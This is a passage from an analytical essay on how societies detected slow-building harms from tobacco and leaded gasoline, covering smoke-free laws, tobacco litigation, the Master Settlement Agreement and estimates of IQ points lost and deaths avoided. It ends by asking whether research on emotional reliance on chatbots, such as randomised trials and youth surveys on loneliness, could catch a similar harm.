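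In 1992 the EPA attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year to second-hand smoke, while all smoking-related diseases together killed hundreds of thousands of smokers a year. Yet lawmakers acted faster on second-hand smoke, because its victims had not chosen the harm. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1987 and on all domestic flights from 1990. By then 44 states restricted smoking in some public places or workplaces, and more than 400 local ordinances were in force.

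Activists often did better in city councils than in state capitals, where the tobacco companies had more lobbyists. The companies responded by supporting state laws with preemption clauses, which could override stricter local rules. Most states had some preemptive tobacco law by the late 1990s.

Many early restrictions were mild. According to *Stuck in Neutral*, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law in 2000, but 26 states and the District of Columbia did by the end of 2014. The strongest laws based on the evidence from the 1980s therefore came two decades later.

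### What price did

A smoking ban protects bystanders, but it also makes smoking inconvenient, so some smokers cut down or quit. Taxes reduce smoking more directly. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* (Levy, Yuan and Li, 2018) uses a computer simulation to estimate how much each kind of measure contributed. The simulation begins with the American population of 1993, divided by age and sex into people who had never used tobacco, current users and former users. Each simulated year, some people start, some quit, some relapse and some die. Introducing a policy changes those rates by an amount taken from earlier research. The table gives some of these assumptions.

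| Policy | Assumed immediate cut in the number of smokers |
|---|---|
| Price rise of 10 percent, ages 10 to 17 | 4% |
| Price rise of 10 percent, ages 35 to 64 | 1% |
| Enforced ban in all indoor workplaces | 6% |
| Heavily publicised media campaign | 6.5% |
| Complete ban on marketing | 5% |
| Large graphic warnings on packs | 4% |
| Small text warnings on packs | 1% |

Teenagers respond most to price because they have less money and are less likely to be heavily addicted. This matters in the long run because nearly everyone who smokes starts before leaving high school.

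The simulation indicates that policies introduced between 1993 and 2017 reduced the number of people who used only cigarettes to about 35 percent below what it would have been without them. Tax increases accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Levy (2018) reported an estimate from an earlier version of the model that policies had cut American smoking by half between 1965 and 2012.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so if the earlier studies exaggerated the effect of workplace bans, the model does too. Levy and his co-authors checked its output against national surveys and found that it overestimated the fall in smoking up to 2002 and underestimated it from 2011 to 2015. The underestimate may be due to e-cigarettes, which the model did not include and which some smokers had begun to use instead.

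The model also counts some of the lawsuits' effect as an effect of taxes, because it measures tax policy by the retail price of a pack, whatever made the price go up. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* gives that price, adjusted for inflation, as $1.75 in 1993, $3.60 in 2002 and $6.60 in 2019. State and federal taxes caused much of the increase, but the companies also raised prices to pay for their legal settlements.

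### Forty years without paying

Smokers first sued the tobacco companies in 1954, after newspapers reported that cigarettes might cause cancer. By one count, they had filed 808 cases by 1984, but none of them received any money.

Most of the early cases never reached trial. To show negligence, a smoker's lawyer had to prove that the company knew enough about the danger to investigate it or warn people, and in the 1950s and 1960s the lawyers had no such proof. Some also argued that a company should pay for a harmful product even if it had not been careless, but courts generally held manufacturers responsible only for risks they could foresee. By the 1960s, the evidence smokers needed was in company files they could not see. Tobacco companies' own laboratories had found that cigarette tar caused cancer in animals.

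A second round of cases began in 1983, when lawyers who had won large sums from asbestos manufacturers turned to tobacco. By then the companies could no longer plausibly say that the danger was unknowable. They told juries instead that smokers had known the risk and taken it anyway, while continuing to deny in public that anyone had proved the risk was real. Juries accepted this defence. The warning label supported it, and addiction was a weak excuse because millions of Americans had quit. Defence lawyers also looked into plaintiffs' private lives for other signs of recklessness.

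The companies also fought lawsuits by running up their opponents' legal costs. They never settled, contested every motion and questioned every possible witness. In a memo to colleagues, J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, borrowed from General Patton to explain that the company had won by "making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

Rose Cipollone's case shows how this worked. She was dying when she sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey in 1983. Four years after her death, a jury awarded her family $400,000, the first time a jury had ordered a cigarette company to pay damages, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 update to the 1965 labelling law barred any claim that companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969. Smokers could still sue for fraud or conspiracy. By then the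 family's lawyers had spent about $3.5 million in time and expenses on the case. *Time* magazine had already estimated the industry's costs at $75 million or more in 1988. The family's lawyers withdrew five months after the ruling.

Legal scholars took this to mean that lawsuits could do little to control tobacco. The outcome was unsurprising because the harm built slowly. Decades after starting to smoke, a single smoker had to show that cigarettes had caused one particular cancer, against a tobacco company that could treat each case as a threat to its whole business.

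### The papers from a lost case

Pretrial discovery lets one side in a lawsuit force the other to hand over internal documents. Cipollone's lawyers used it to obtain papers suggesting that the companies had hidden what they knew about how harmful and addictive cigarettes were. In a related case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin reviewed more documents and concluded that the industry had moved research that might link smoking to disease into secret projects, while publicising work on other causes. He also ruled that the companies could not keep the papers confidential as communications with their lawyers, because the lawyers had taken part in a continuing fraud. A higher court removed him from the case for calling the industry "the king of concealment and disinformation", but agreed that his evidence could support his conclusion.

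In February 1994 David Kessler, the head of the FDA, wrote to the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, a lobbying group, about mounting evidence that cigarette makers controlled the nicotine that satisfied smokers' addiction. His letter, which relied mainly on a document from the Cipollone case, made front-page news.

The leaked papers that contradicted the seven tobacco executives that spring came from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. They indicated that the company had studied nicotine for years and withheld its findings. Its lawyers had helped manage scientific research, which let the company claim legal privilege over results it disliked. Some papers contained directions for disposing of damaging documents. Former Philip Morris employees told the FDA that the company controlled the nicotine in its brands. The best-known line in the industry's files, "Doubt is our product," comes from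 a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal that described doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

By the 1990s, 80 to 90 percent of Americans already knew that smoking was harmful. From the papers, they learned that the companies had known too, and had paid to keep the harm in dispute. That made it much harder for the companies to tell juries that smokers had made a free and informed choice, and for politicians to accept the companies' donations.

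### States that had never smoked

On 23 May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco industry on behalf of the state rather than sick smokers. He argued that the companies had injured the state because its taxpayers had to pay for smokers' treatment under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

This removed the companies' best defence, that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, because the plaintiff was a state. Moore also brought the case before a judge without a jury. In February 1995 the judge ruled that the companies could not rely on smokers' choices to escape liability.

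It also solved the problem of proof. Moore planned to use statistics to show what share of Medicaid costs came from smoking, then divide the bill among the companies by market share. He did not have to prove why any particular patient had fallen ill or whose cigarettes that patient had smoked. Slow-building harms make those facts hard for individual plaintiffs to prove, and losses across a population are much easier to establish. Florida rewrote a law in 1994 to explicitly allow such statistical proof, and its supreme court upheld most of the law, four to three.

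Smokers die younger, so a state saves money on the care they would have needed in old age. The companies could reply that a state claiming its extra costs should subtract those savings.

The states' lawsuits against the tobacco companies never reached a final ruling. Private law firms had joined the states in return for fees if they won, so the companies could no longer exhaust their opponents. By 1997, 41 states had sued. In March of that year Liggett, the smallest of the main manufacturers, broke with the others, admitting that nicotine was addictive and that the industry had aimed at minors. It also gave the states its documents. Mississippi settled in July for at least $3.3 billion over 25 years, and Florida and Texas settled after it. Minnesota settled in May 1998, during closing arguments in a three-month trial. Its lawyers had forced the companies to produce millions of pages of documents,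 and the settlement required the industry to pay for a public depository in Minneapolis for ten years.

### The settlement of 1998

The states first sought a single national deal. In June 1997 their attorneys general announced a proposal that would have given the FDA power over tobacco, and a bill based on it reached the Senate the following year. The version senators debated would have set aside $2.5 billion a year to prevent tobacco use and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. The industry fought the bill and the Senate rejected it. Some health advocates had also disliked the original proposal because it would have limited future lawsuits.

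The attorneys general went back to the companies and negotiated a narrower agreement that did not need Congress. They signed the Master Settlement Agreement on 23 November 1998. Lester and Cork, in *A Complex Achievement*, call it the largest legal settlement in American history.

| | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Parties | 46 states and the major cigarette companies; the other four states had already settled |
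| Payments | An expected $206 billion by 2025, with yearly payments continuing indefinitely |
| Marketing | No cartoon characters, less sponsorship of public events, no targeting of young people |
| Industry groups | Three closed, including the research council that grew out of the 1954 Frank Statement |
| Documents | Public access to internal papers released in lawsuits |
| Prevention | A new foundation to reduce teenage smoking |

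Together with the four earlier deals, the settlement came to about $246 billion. On the day it was reached, manufacturers raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, which Choices (2004), an agricultural economics magazine, calls the largest increase ever. In effect, the companies collected the money from smokers and passed it to the states.

### How much difference did the money make?

*The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption* (2004) used national data from 1990 to 2002 to estimate how much people would have smoked without the settlement. It found that by 2002 the state settlements together had reduced smoking by 13 percent among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5 percent among those aged 21 to 64. Most of the reduction came from higher prices, though other provisions also seemed to affect the young.

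If 24 percent of adults smoke, cutting the number of smokers by 5 percent lowers the smoking rate only to 22.8 percent.

The 45 cents raised the price by 21 percent, which earlier research implied would reduce smoking during pregnancy by between 7 and 21 percent. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking* examined the records of 10 million births from 1996 to early 2000 and found a much smaller decline, after accounting for the existing downward trend in smoking. Perhaps the women who still smoked while pregnant were the most heavily addicted. The study ended little more than a year after the price rise, so it could not detect slower effects, such as fewer teenagers taking up smoking.

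The foundation created by the settlement ran blunt advertisements aimed at teenagers under the name "truth". The settlement barred the foundation from "vilification" of tobacco companies, and in 2001 the manufacturer Lorillard accused it of breaking that rule. The foundation won after five years in court.

The main complaint about the settlement is that it didn't require the states to spend the money on reducing smoking, even though they had sued to recover the cost of smoking. Most of the money went into general budgets, and HHS reports that observers considered the lack of steady funding for prevention the settlement's greatest disappointment. Since the payments depend on cigarette sales, the states also gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke. By April 2020 they had received $138.8 billion, less than originally estimated. Lester and Cork attribute the shortfall partly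 to falling consumption and partly to the largest manufacturers losing business to smaller ones. Several states had already borrowed against future payments, so a rapid drop in smoking would have hurt their finances while improving their residents' health.

Others objected to how the states got the money. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* points out that attorneys general and companies had in effect agreed on a tax and a set of regulations without the normal political process, and that the terms may have reduced competition among cigarette makers. The burden also fell largely on smokers, who by then tended to be poorer and less educated than other Americans. Evans, Ringel and Stech estimate that cigarette companies lose only 8 cents of profit for every dollar a cigarette tax raises, because they can pass the rest on to customers. If the settlement worked the same way, it punished the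 companies far less than its size suggests. A legislature could have raised the price by 45 cents with an ordinary tax, but Congress had just shown how hard it was to pass any tobacco bill the industry opposed.

### Did the lawsuits lead or follow?

Adult smoking declined faster, in proportion, after the lawsuits succeeded. The smoking rate fell from 42 percent to 25 percent between 1965 and 1995, before the companies had paid anyone, a reduction of about four-tenths. Over the next thirty years it fell to 9 percent, a reduction of more than six-tenths. Measured in percentage points, the decline was 17.7 in the first period and 15.6 in the second, so on that measure the lawsuits made no visible difference to a decline that was already under way.

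The lawsuits can explain only part of that later decline, since taxes and smoke-free laws both became much stronger in the same period. E-cigarettes may have helped too. About 6.7 percent of adults used them in 2025, according to Norris and colleagues, though some of those people had never smoked. When Fortune (2026) reported the latest figures, it credited taxes, prices, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes. It did not mention the courts, although the lawsuits led to one of the largest price rises.

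The courts acted long after the science on smoking was established. Doctors had known for more than thirty years that smoking caused lung cancer when Mississippi filed its case, and HHS dates the first deep effect of litigation on tobacco policy to about 1994. But the courts led in exposing the companies' conduct. Lawsuits brought out internal papers that no regulator or legislature had forced into the open, and later action against the industry built on them. In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a civil racketeering case brought by the Justice Department that the companies had deceived the public for decades. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

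In the same year, Congress finally gave the FDA authority over cigarettes, using language from a bill that the lawsuits had produced and the Senate had rejected eleven years earlier, in 1998. This partly supports the conditional reading. Smoking fell for thirty years without access to the companies' secrets, but disclosure helped raise prices and weaken the industry's hold on Congress. Faster access to the documents would probably have saved many lives, because the animal experiments that smokers' lawyers needed were already in the companies' files when the first label went on a pack.

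## What did the delay cost, and what can two cases show?

EPA economists estimated the benefits of just one rule, the 1985 lead limit. Researchers have since tried to add up the damage from the whole leaded era, and for smoking they have also estimated how many deaths tobacco control prevented. The fairest way to judge the record is to measure the harm people suffered and the harm they avoided in the same unit, using IQ points for lead and early deaths for smoking.

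### The IQ points that lead took

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much childhood lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015. For 1976 onward, they used the national health surveys, which tested the blood of 11,616 young children over four decades. No such tests exist for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from the use of leaded gasoline, based on how closely the two were related from 1976 to 1993. They sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead, gave each band an IQ loss based on the pooled study by Lanphear and colleagues, and multiplied that loss by the number of people in the band.

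The losses came to about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1961 and 1975 made up a fifth of the population but bore about 42 percent of the loss:

| Born | Average loss | People alive in 2015 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 4.8 points | 22.4 million | 107 million points |
| 1966–70 | 5.9 points | 20.8 million | 123 million points |
| 1971–75 | 5.7 points | 20.3 million | 116 million points |
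| All years | 2.6 points | 318.5 million | 824 million points |

In 1965, Clair Patterson published his warning about lead in the air. Children born in the next ten years lost about 239 million IQ points, more than a quarter of the total. Faster action on gasoline could not have prevented all of that loss, since some of the lead came from paint, pipes and food cans, but the figure shows roughly how much harm a decade of delay did.

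The loss was also uneven. In the 1976–1980 survey, black children aged three to five had an average blood lead level of 20.8 µg/dL, compared with 14.9 for white children.

The estimate is weakest for the years before 1976, because it assumes that blood lead rose with gasoline use the same way it later fell. By the 1970s a lot of lead had built up in city soil, which could have changed that relationship. McFarland and colleagues respond that in other countries blood lead rose with gasoline lead by about as much as it later fell. Other errors probably make the total too low. The method may miss children whose homes had lead paint or lead pipes, and a single blood test is a poor measure of how long a child was exposed.

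Similar arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the IQ points saved by removing lead. About 82 million of the Americans alive in 2015 had been born in the previous twenty years. Suppose that without any action they would have lost 5.7 points each, like the children of the early 1970s, and that they actually lost about one, which is close to Bellinger's figure for the mid-2000s. Removing lead then saved them about 390 million points, nearly half as many as everyone alive in 2015 had lost to lead.

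A commentary in Resources, a publication of the research group Resources for the Future, starts from a 2002 estimate by Scott Grosse and colleagues that the fall in lead between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s raised the total lifetime earnings of each year's newborns by $110 billion to $320 billion. Studies from the 1990s had suggested that a 1 percent higher IQ raises earnings by about 2 percent. Later research on men found an increase of between 0.6 and 1.4 percent, which reduces the estimated gain to between $70 billion and $150 billion for each year's newborns.

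Even the lower range is large compared with the cost of removing lead. It also leaves out any effect on crime, or on people's ability to turn up for work and concentrate, which may matter more for earnings than IQ does.

### A century of hair from Utah

Old hair can show how much lead people were exposed to in the decades before the national surveys. In *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026) measured the lead in 47 hair samples dating from 1916 to 2024. The samples came from people around Salt Lake City who could provide both fresh hair and hair kept from their childhood.

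| Years | Average lead in hair (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| 1916–59 | 43.0 |
| 1960–69 | 60.5 |
| 1970–79 | 49.7 |
| 1980–89 | 14.9 |
| 1990–99 | 9.6 |
| 2000–09 | 2.3 |
| 2010–19 | 1.4 |
| 2020–24 | 0.5 |

Lead in hair fell about a hundredfold from the 1960s and 1970s to the 2020s, and Cerling and colleagues credit environmental regulation. But the Salt Lake Valley also had two large lead smelters, at Murray and Midvale, which had both closed by 1972. The smelters probably explain why hair from before 1960 already held so much lead, and their closure would have reduced exposure even if cars had kept burning leaded gasoline. The steep drop between the 1970s and the 1980s fits the phase-down of leaded gasoline better than the smelter closures, although smelter dust may have lingered.

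The sample is small, with fewer than 11 hairs from each period before 2020. The study also tends to compare children with the same people as adults, and small children take in more lead, so age may explain some of the difference. Age is unlikely to explain most of it, because average blood lead also fell about 19-fold between the late 1970s and the 2010s when the comparison was only among American children aged one to five.

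### Deaths from smoking, and deaths avoided

*Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (2014), by the Yale biostatistician Theodore Holford and colleagues, models how each generation of Americans actually smoked and how it would probably have smoked without tobacco control after 1964, then compares the resulting deaths. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre whose staff worked on the study, reports the results in *8 million lives saved over 50 years by quitting smoking* (2014). Smoking killed about 17.6 million Americans in the half-century after the surgeon general's 1964 report, and tobacco control prevented another 8 million early deaths.

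Tobacco control therefore prevented about 31 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have happened. The share rose from 11 percent in the first decade to 48 percent in 2004–2012, according to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*. People whose deaths were prevented gained an average of 19.6 years of life.

The medical news site 2 Minute Medicine puts the deaths avoided at 7.4 to 8.3 million. It adds that the true number may be higher, because the model used risk figures from 1999 that understate how dangerous smoking is. The range looks narrow for a calculation that depends on how many Americans would have quit after reading the news if no government had acted, which nobody knows.

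Estimates of tobacco control's effect on life expectancy differ more. Holford attributes 30 percent of the 7.8-year gain in 40-year-old men's life expectancy after 1964 to tobacco control. Van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012), in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, credit it with 9 percent of men's gain since 1960 and 14 percent of women's. Some of the gap is probably due to the starting age. Holford's figure starts at age 40, but life expectancy is usually measured from birth, so its rise also reflects fewer infant deaths, which have little to do with cigarettes.

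The deaths have continued long after smoking began to decline. In the 2010s cigarettes killed about 480,000 Americans a year, including those killed by secondhand smoke, according to *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use*. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* put the worldwide toll in 2020 at five to six million a year. Tobacco killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, and it may kill a billion in this one if current smoking patterns continue.

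### The price of a year's delay

The historian Robert Proctor uses a rule of thumb that about one smoker dies for every million cigarettes smoked. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* gives the same rate for the United States and Canada, and about 1.3 deaths per million for Britain. We can use this rule to estimate the deaths caused by the nine-year delay between the surgeon general's report and 1973, when cigarette consumption per adult began to fall every year.

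If the decline had started one year earlier and followed the same course, by 2012 each adult would have had one fewer year at the old level of around 4,000 cigarettes and one more year at the 2012 level of about 1,200.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Extra cigarettes per adult from one year's delay | 4,000 − 1,200 = 2,800 |
| American adults in the mid-1960s | about 120 million |
| Extra cigarettes in total | about 336 billion |
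| Extra deaths, at one per million | about 336,000 |

At that rate, nine years of delay led to about 3 million deaths, compared with the 8 million lives that tobacco control had saved by 2012. Many of those deaths would come decades after the smoking that caused them.

The calculation probably errs in both directions. It holds the number of adults at its 1960s level, although the population grew, which makes the figure too low. The rule also seems to underestimate deaths. Someone who smokes a pack a day for 50 years smokes 365,000 cigarettes, so the rule implies that smoking kills about a third of such people, when it actually kills most smokers who start young and never quit. On the other hand, the calculation treats all nine years as avoidable, which makes the figure too high. Cigarettes are addictive, and no law could have started a steady decline immediately after Luther Terry's press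 conference.

### What nobody could undo

Late action on smoking still helped people who already smoked. A tax rise in 1990 could save the life of a man who had smoked since 1970 if it led him to quit. People who quit before 40 avoid nearly all the excess risk of dying early, and former smokers as a group have only about a quarter of the excess risk of those who keep smoking.

Lead was different because removing it from gasoline protected children not yet born but could not restore the IQ points already lost by a fifteen-year-old who had grown up beside a main road. McFarland and colleagues expect the national loss to shrink only to about 709 million IQ points by 2030, as people who grew up in the worst years die. In Duke University's *Lead exposure last century shrank IQ scores half Americans*, Aaron Reuben, one of the three researchers, said that lead seems to be "an insult carried in the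 body", unlike an injury that heals.

The damage may go beyond IQ. The team later used the same approach and estimated that lead had caused more depression, anxiety and milder distress across several generations. In Duke University's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024), Reuben compares the effect on most people to a low-grade fever, which would not send anyone to hospital. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites early evidence, from a conference abstract, that links lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to memory problems half a century later.

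The lead also remains in soil and sediment at high concentrations, and other uses of lead continue. McFarland and colleagues cite a UNICEF estimate that 800 million children worldwide have high exposure, largely because poorly regulated workshops recycle batteries.

On this evidence, the pessimists are right about how much damage the delay did. Action on lead and smoking prevented enormous harm, but in both cases the harm already done was greater, and much of it was permanent.

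### The harms that nobody noticed

We know about the harms from lead and tobacco because people eventually noticed them. If another product has slightly worsened everyone's health for fifty years and nobody has looked, it will not appear in any history. We therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how often societies catch slow-building harms, since the histories of lead and tobacco would be the same whether societies had caught two such harms out of two or two out of two hundred.

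This is mainly a problem for optimists, who can't use a list of caught harms to show that societies usually catch them. Pessimists' evidence is incomplete too, because a harm that officials catch early rarely becomes famous. In the late 1970s American scientists worried that nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, could form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the reaction. It then began testing bacon, and within a year nearly all of it had no measurable nitrosamines. Few people remember this, though there are books about the fight over cigarettes.

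Larger collections of cases do not solve the problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers lead, mercury, pesticides, asbestos-like industrial hazards such as beryllium, and many other dangers. Its editors chose the topics with their advisers and asked people who had already studied each one at length to write about it. In most of the histories, governments had early warnings and did nothing. These cases are good evidence of how delay happens, but they can't show how often.

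Two cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Lead is a counterexample to the claim that markets and medicine will reliably notice a slow-building harm in time, and smoking to the claim that a rich industry always wins. Each history also allows comparisons, which are more useful than a count of cases. American refiners stopped putting lead in car fuel decades ago but still put it in fuel for small aircraft. The chemical is the same, so circumstances must explain the difference. Such comparisons are the best support for the conditional reading, because the harms that would test it most directly are those that arose where its conditions were absent, and those harms may remain undiscovered.

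### Harms that turned out not to exist

The record of lead and tobacco also leaves out feared dangers that proved unfounded. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on reasonable signs of harm before they have proof, say it produces many such false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection. They gathered 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had restricted something and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

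Their full list divides up like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism |
| Other risks ignored by the critics | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

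The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food treated with radiation, and a disease of maize.

The swine flu vaccination programme led to deaths. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme, and the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated.

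Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of their work for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, and uncertain correlations as proof of cause. He argued that a reviewer using these rules could classify a nonexistent danger as real, which might explain why Hansen and Tickner found so few false alarms.

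Cox is right that the total depends heavily on the counting rules. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and governments had restricted them all, there would be 20 false alarms instead of four. Evidence of safety is also very hard to get. Hansen and Tickner report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their argument is strengthened by the fact that the critics had every reason to list their best examples, and most of those were weak. But the 88 disputed cases aren't a fair sample of regulation, just as lead and tobacco aren't a fair sample of slow-building harms, so neither side can calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

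The definition also leaves out some of the damage that false alarms do. British parents refused the measles vaccine for their children because of a scare that no regulator had endorsed. A restriction can stop people from building something useful, and nobody can count the lost benefits. The policy analyst John Graham argued that caution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 kept the United States from building nuclear plants and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had collapsed before the accident, mainly because the plants cost too much and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They are probably right about the timing, but fear may still have played a part afterwards.

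False alarms about slow-building harms can also last a long time. The United States required a warning on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists learned only later that this probably doesn't happen in people. The mistake did fairly little harm, because companies developed other sweeteners.

The same test suggests that officials should have accepted the risk of a false alarm over leaded gasoline in 1925. According to the European Environment Agency, refiners could have used an equally effective alcohol additive that experts considered cleaner. Leaded exhaust did irreversible harm to children who breathed it. If governments had banned tetraethyl lead and it had later proved harmless, drivers might have paid more for fuel for some years, but governments could have lifted the ban.

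## Do AI's slow harms have the features that made lead and smoking catchable?

Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, some for comfort or company. Some confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Others use apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Critics fear that relying on chatbots emotionally for years could leave people lonelier or less able to deal with one another. It could also do good, and some short-term studies have found that chatbots make people feel less lonely.

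Emotional reliance on AI is a good test of whether researchers could catch a slow-building harm, because any harm from it would probably be small for most users and build up over time. The table compares it with lead and smoking on seven features that affected how easily people could detect those harms and act on them.

| Feature | Lead | Cigarettes | Emotional reliance on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
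| Measurable dose | Blood lead level | Cigarettes a day | Easier to record, harder to interpret |
| Comparison group without exposure | Almost nobody by the 1970s | Millions of non-smokers | Easier than lead, but getting harder |
| Definite outcome | IQ scores | Deaths from lung cancer | Much harder than smoking, a little harder than lead |
| Data that outsiders can collect | Blood, teeth, air and ice | Interviews and death records | Harder, because companies hold the best data |
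| Product that stays the same | One compound for decades | Gradual changes, such as filters | Harder |
| Available substitute | Other ways to raise octane | None that satisfied most smokers | Probably easier |
| Identifiable maker | A few additive makers | A few large companies | Easy to identify, but the harm is harder to trace |

### What counts as a dose?

A chatbot company can record every message and the time a user sent it. Lead researchers had to estimate a child's past exposure from a baby tooth, and smoking researchers relied on what people remembered.

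Researchers at MIT and OpenAI used such records in a randomised trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. The nine groups exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

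By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those who got personal questions were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

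People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This resembles the pattern among smokers, whose risk of lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked, but it is much weaker evidence of cause. The researchers randomised the chatbot version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day and ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Someone going through a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and also end the month lonelier.

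The random assignment did affect how long people talked, with those given the expressive voice averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. But the two groups also had different chatbots, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra minutes. A trial that randomly assigned some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for thirty would test that effect directly.

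Counting minutes is also a cruder measure than counting cigarettes, because ten minutes of help with a spreadsheet may affect someone very differently from ten minutes of confiding. Even that distinction may mislead, since among the heavier users in the trial, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

### Finding people who don't use chatbots

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they warn that the average fall in loneliness could have come from something else, such as the holidays. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included such a group. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or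 relationships. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the researchers could not randomise how people saw it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

The result is mildly reassuring, but the trial could have missed a meaningful harm. A simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The five-point IQ gap that Herbert Needleman found between high-lead and low-lead children was about 0.33 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed the same people four times, which makes a comparison more sensitive, but three weeks is a very short time for a slow-building harm to appear.

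Surveys can cover far more people than experiments but can't assign them to groups. Between May and August 2026, the polling company Gallup and a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

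Gallup's researchers pointed out that this link does not show that AI friendship makes people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI, or something else may cause both. For example, the survey also linked frequent scrolling through short videos to loneliness, and people who spend all evening on their phones may both scroll more and talk to chatbots more. Ronald Fisher raised both objections about smoking, and researchers answered him partly by following healthy people for years and partly by showing how large the effect was. A single survey can't follow people over time, and nobody has found an effect of chatbots on loneliness anywhere near as large as the effect of smoking on lung cancer.

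Another weakness is that Gallup used online samples instead of selecting people at random in 14 of the 16 countries, so the survey may include too many young people who spend a lot of time online (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026).

There are still plenty of light users to study. Nearly half of the young people Gallup surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI at most a few times in the past month. But American children are starting early. In a representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, described in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had tried a chatbot or AI companion, as had more than a third of the nine-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. *Most tweens and teens use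 AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five American teenagers use chatbots for these purposes.

As chatbots spread, the remaining non-users will become less typical. A teenager who avoids them in 2030 may have unusually strict parents or unusually strong opinions, and will still have friends who use them. Researchers now have a much better comparison group than lead researchers had in the 1970s, but they could lose it within a few years. Contamination can make a comparison group badly misleading, as it did when Robert Kehoe used villagers whose pottery contained lead.

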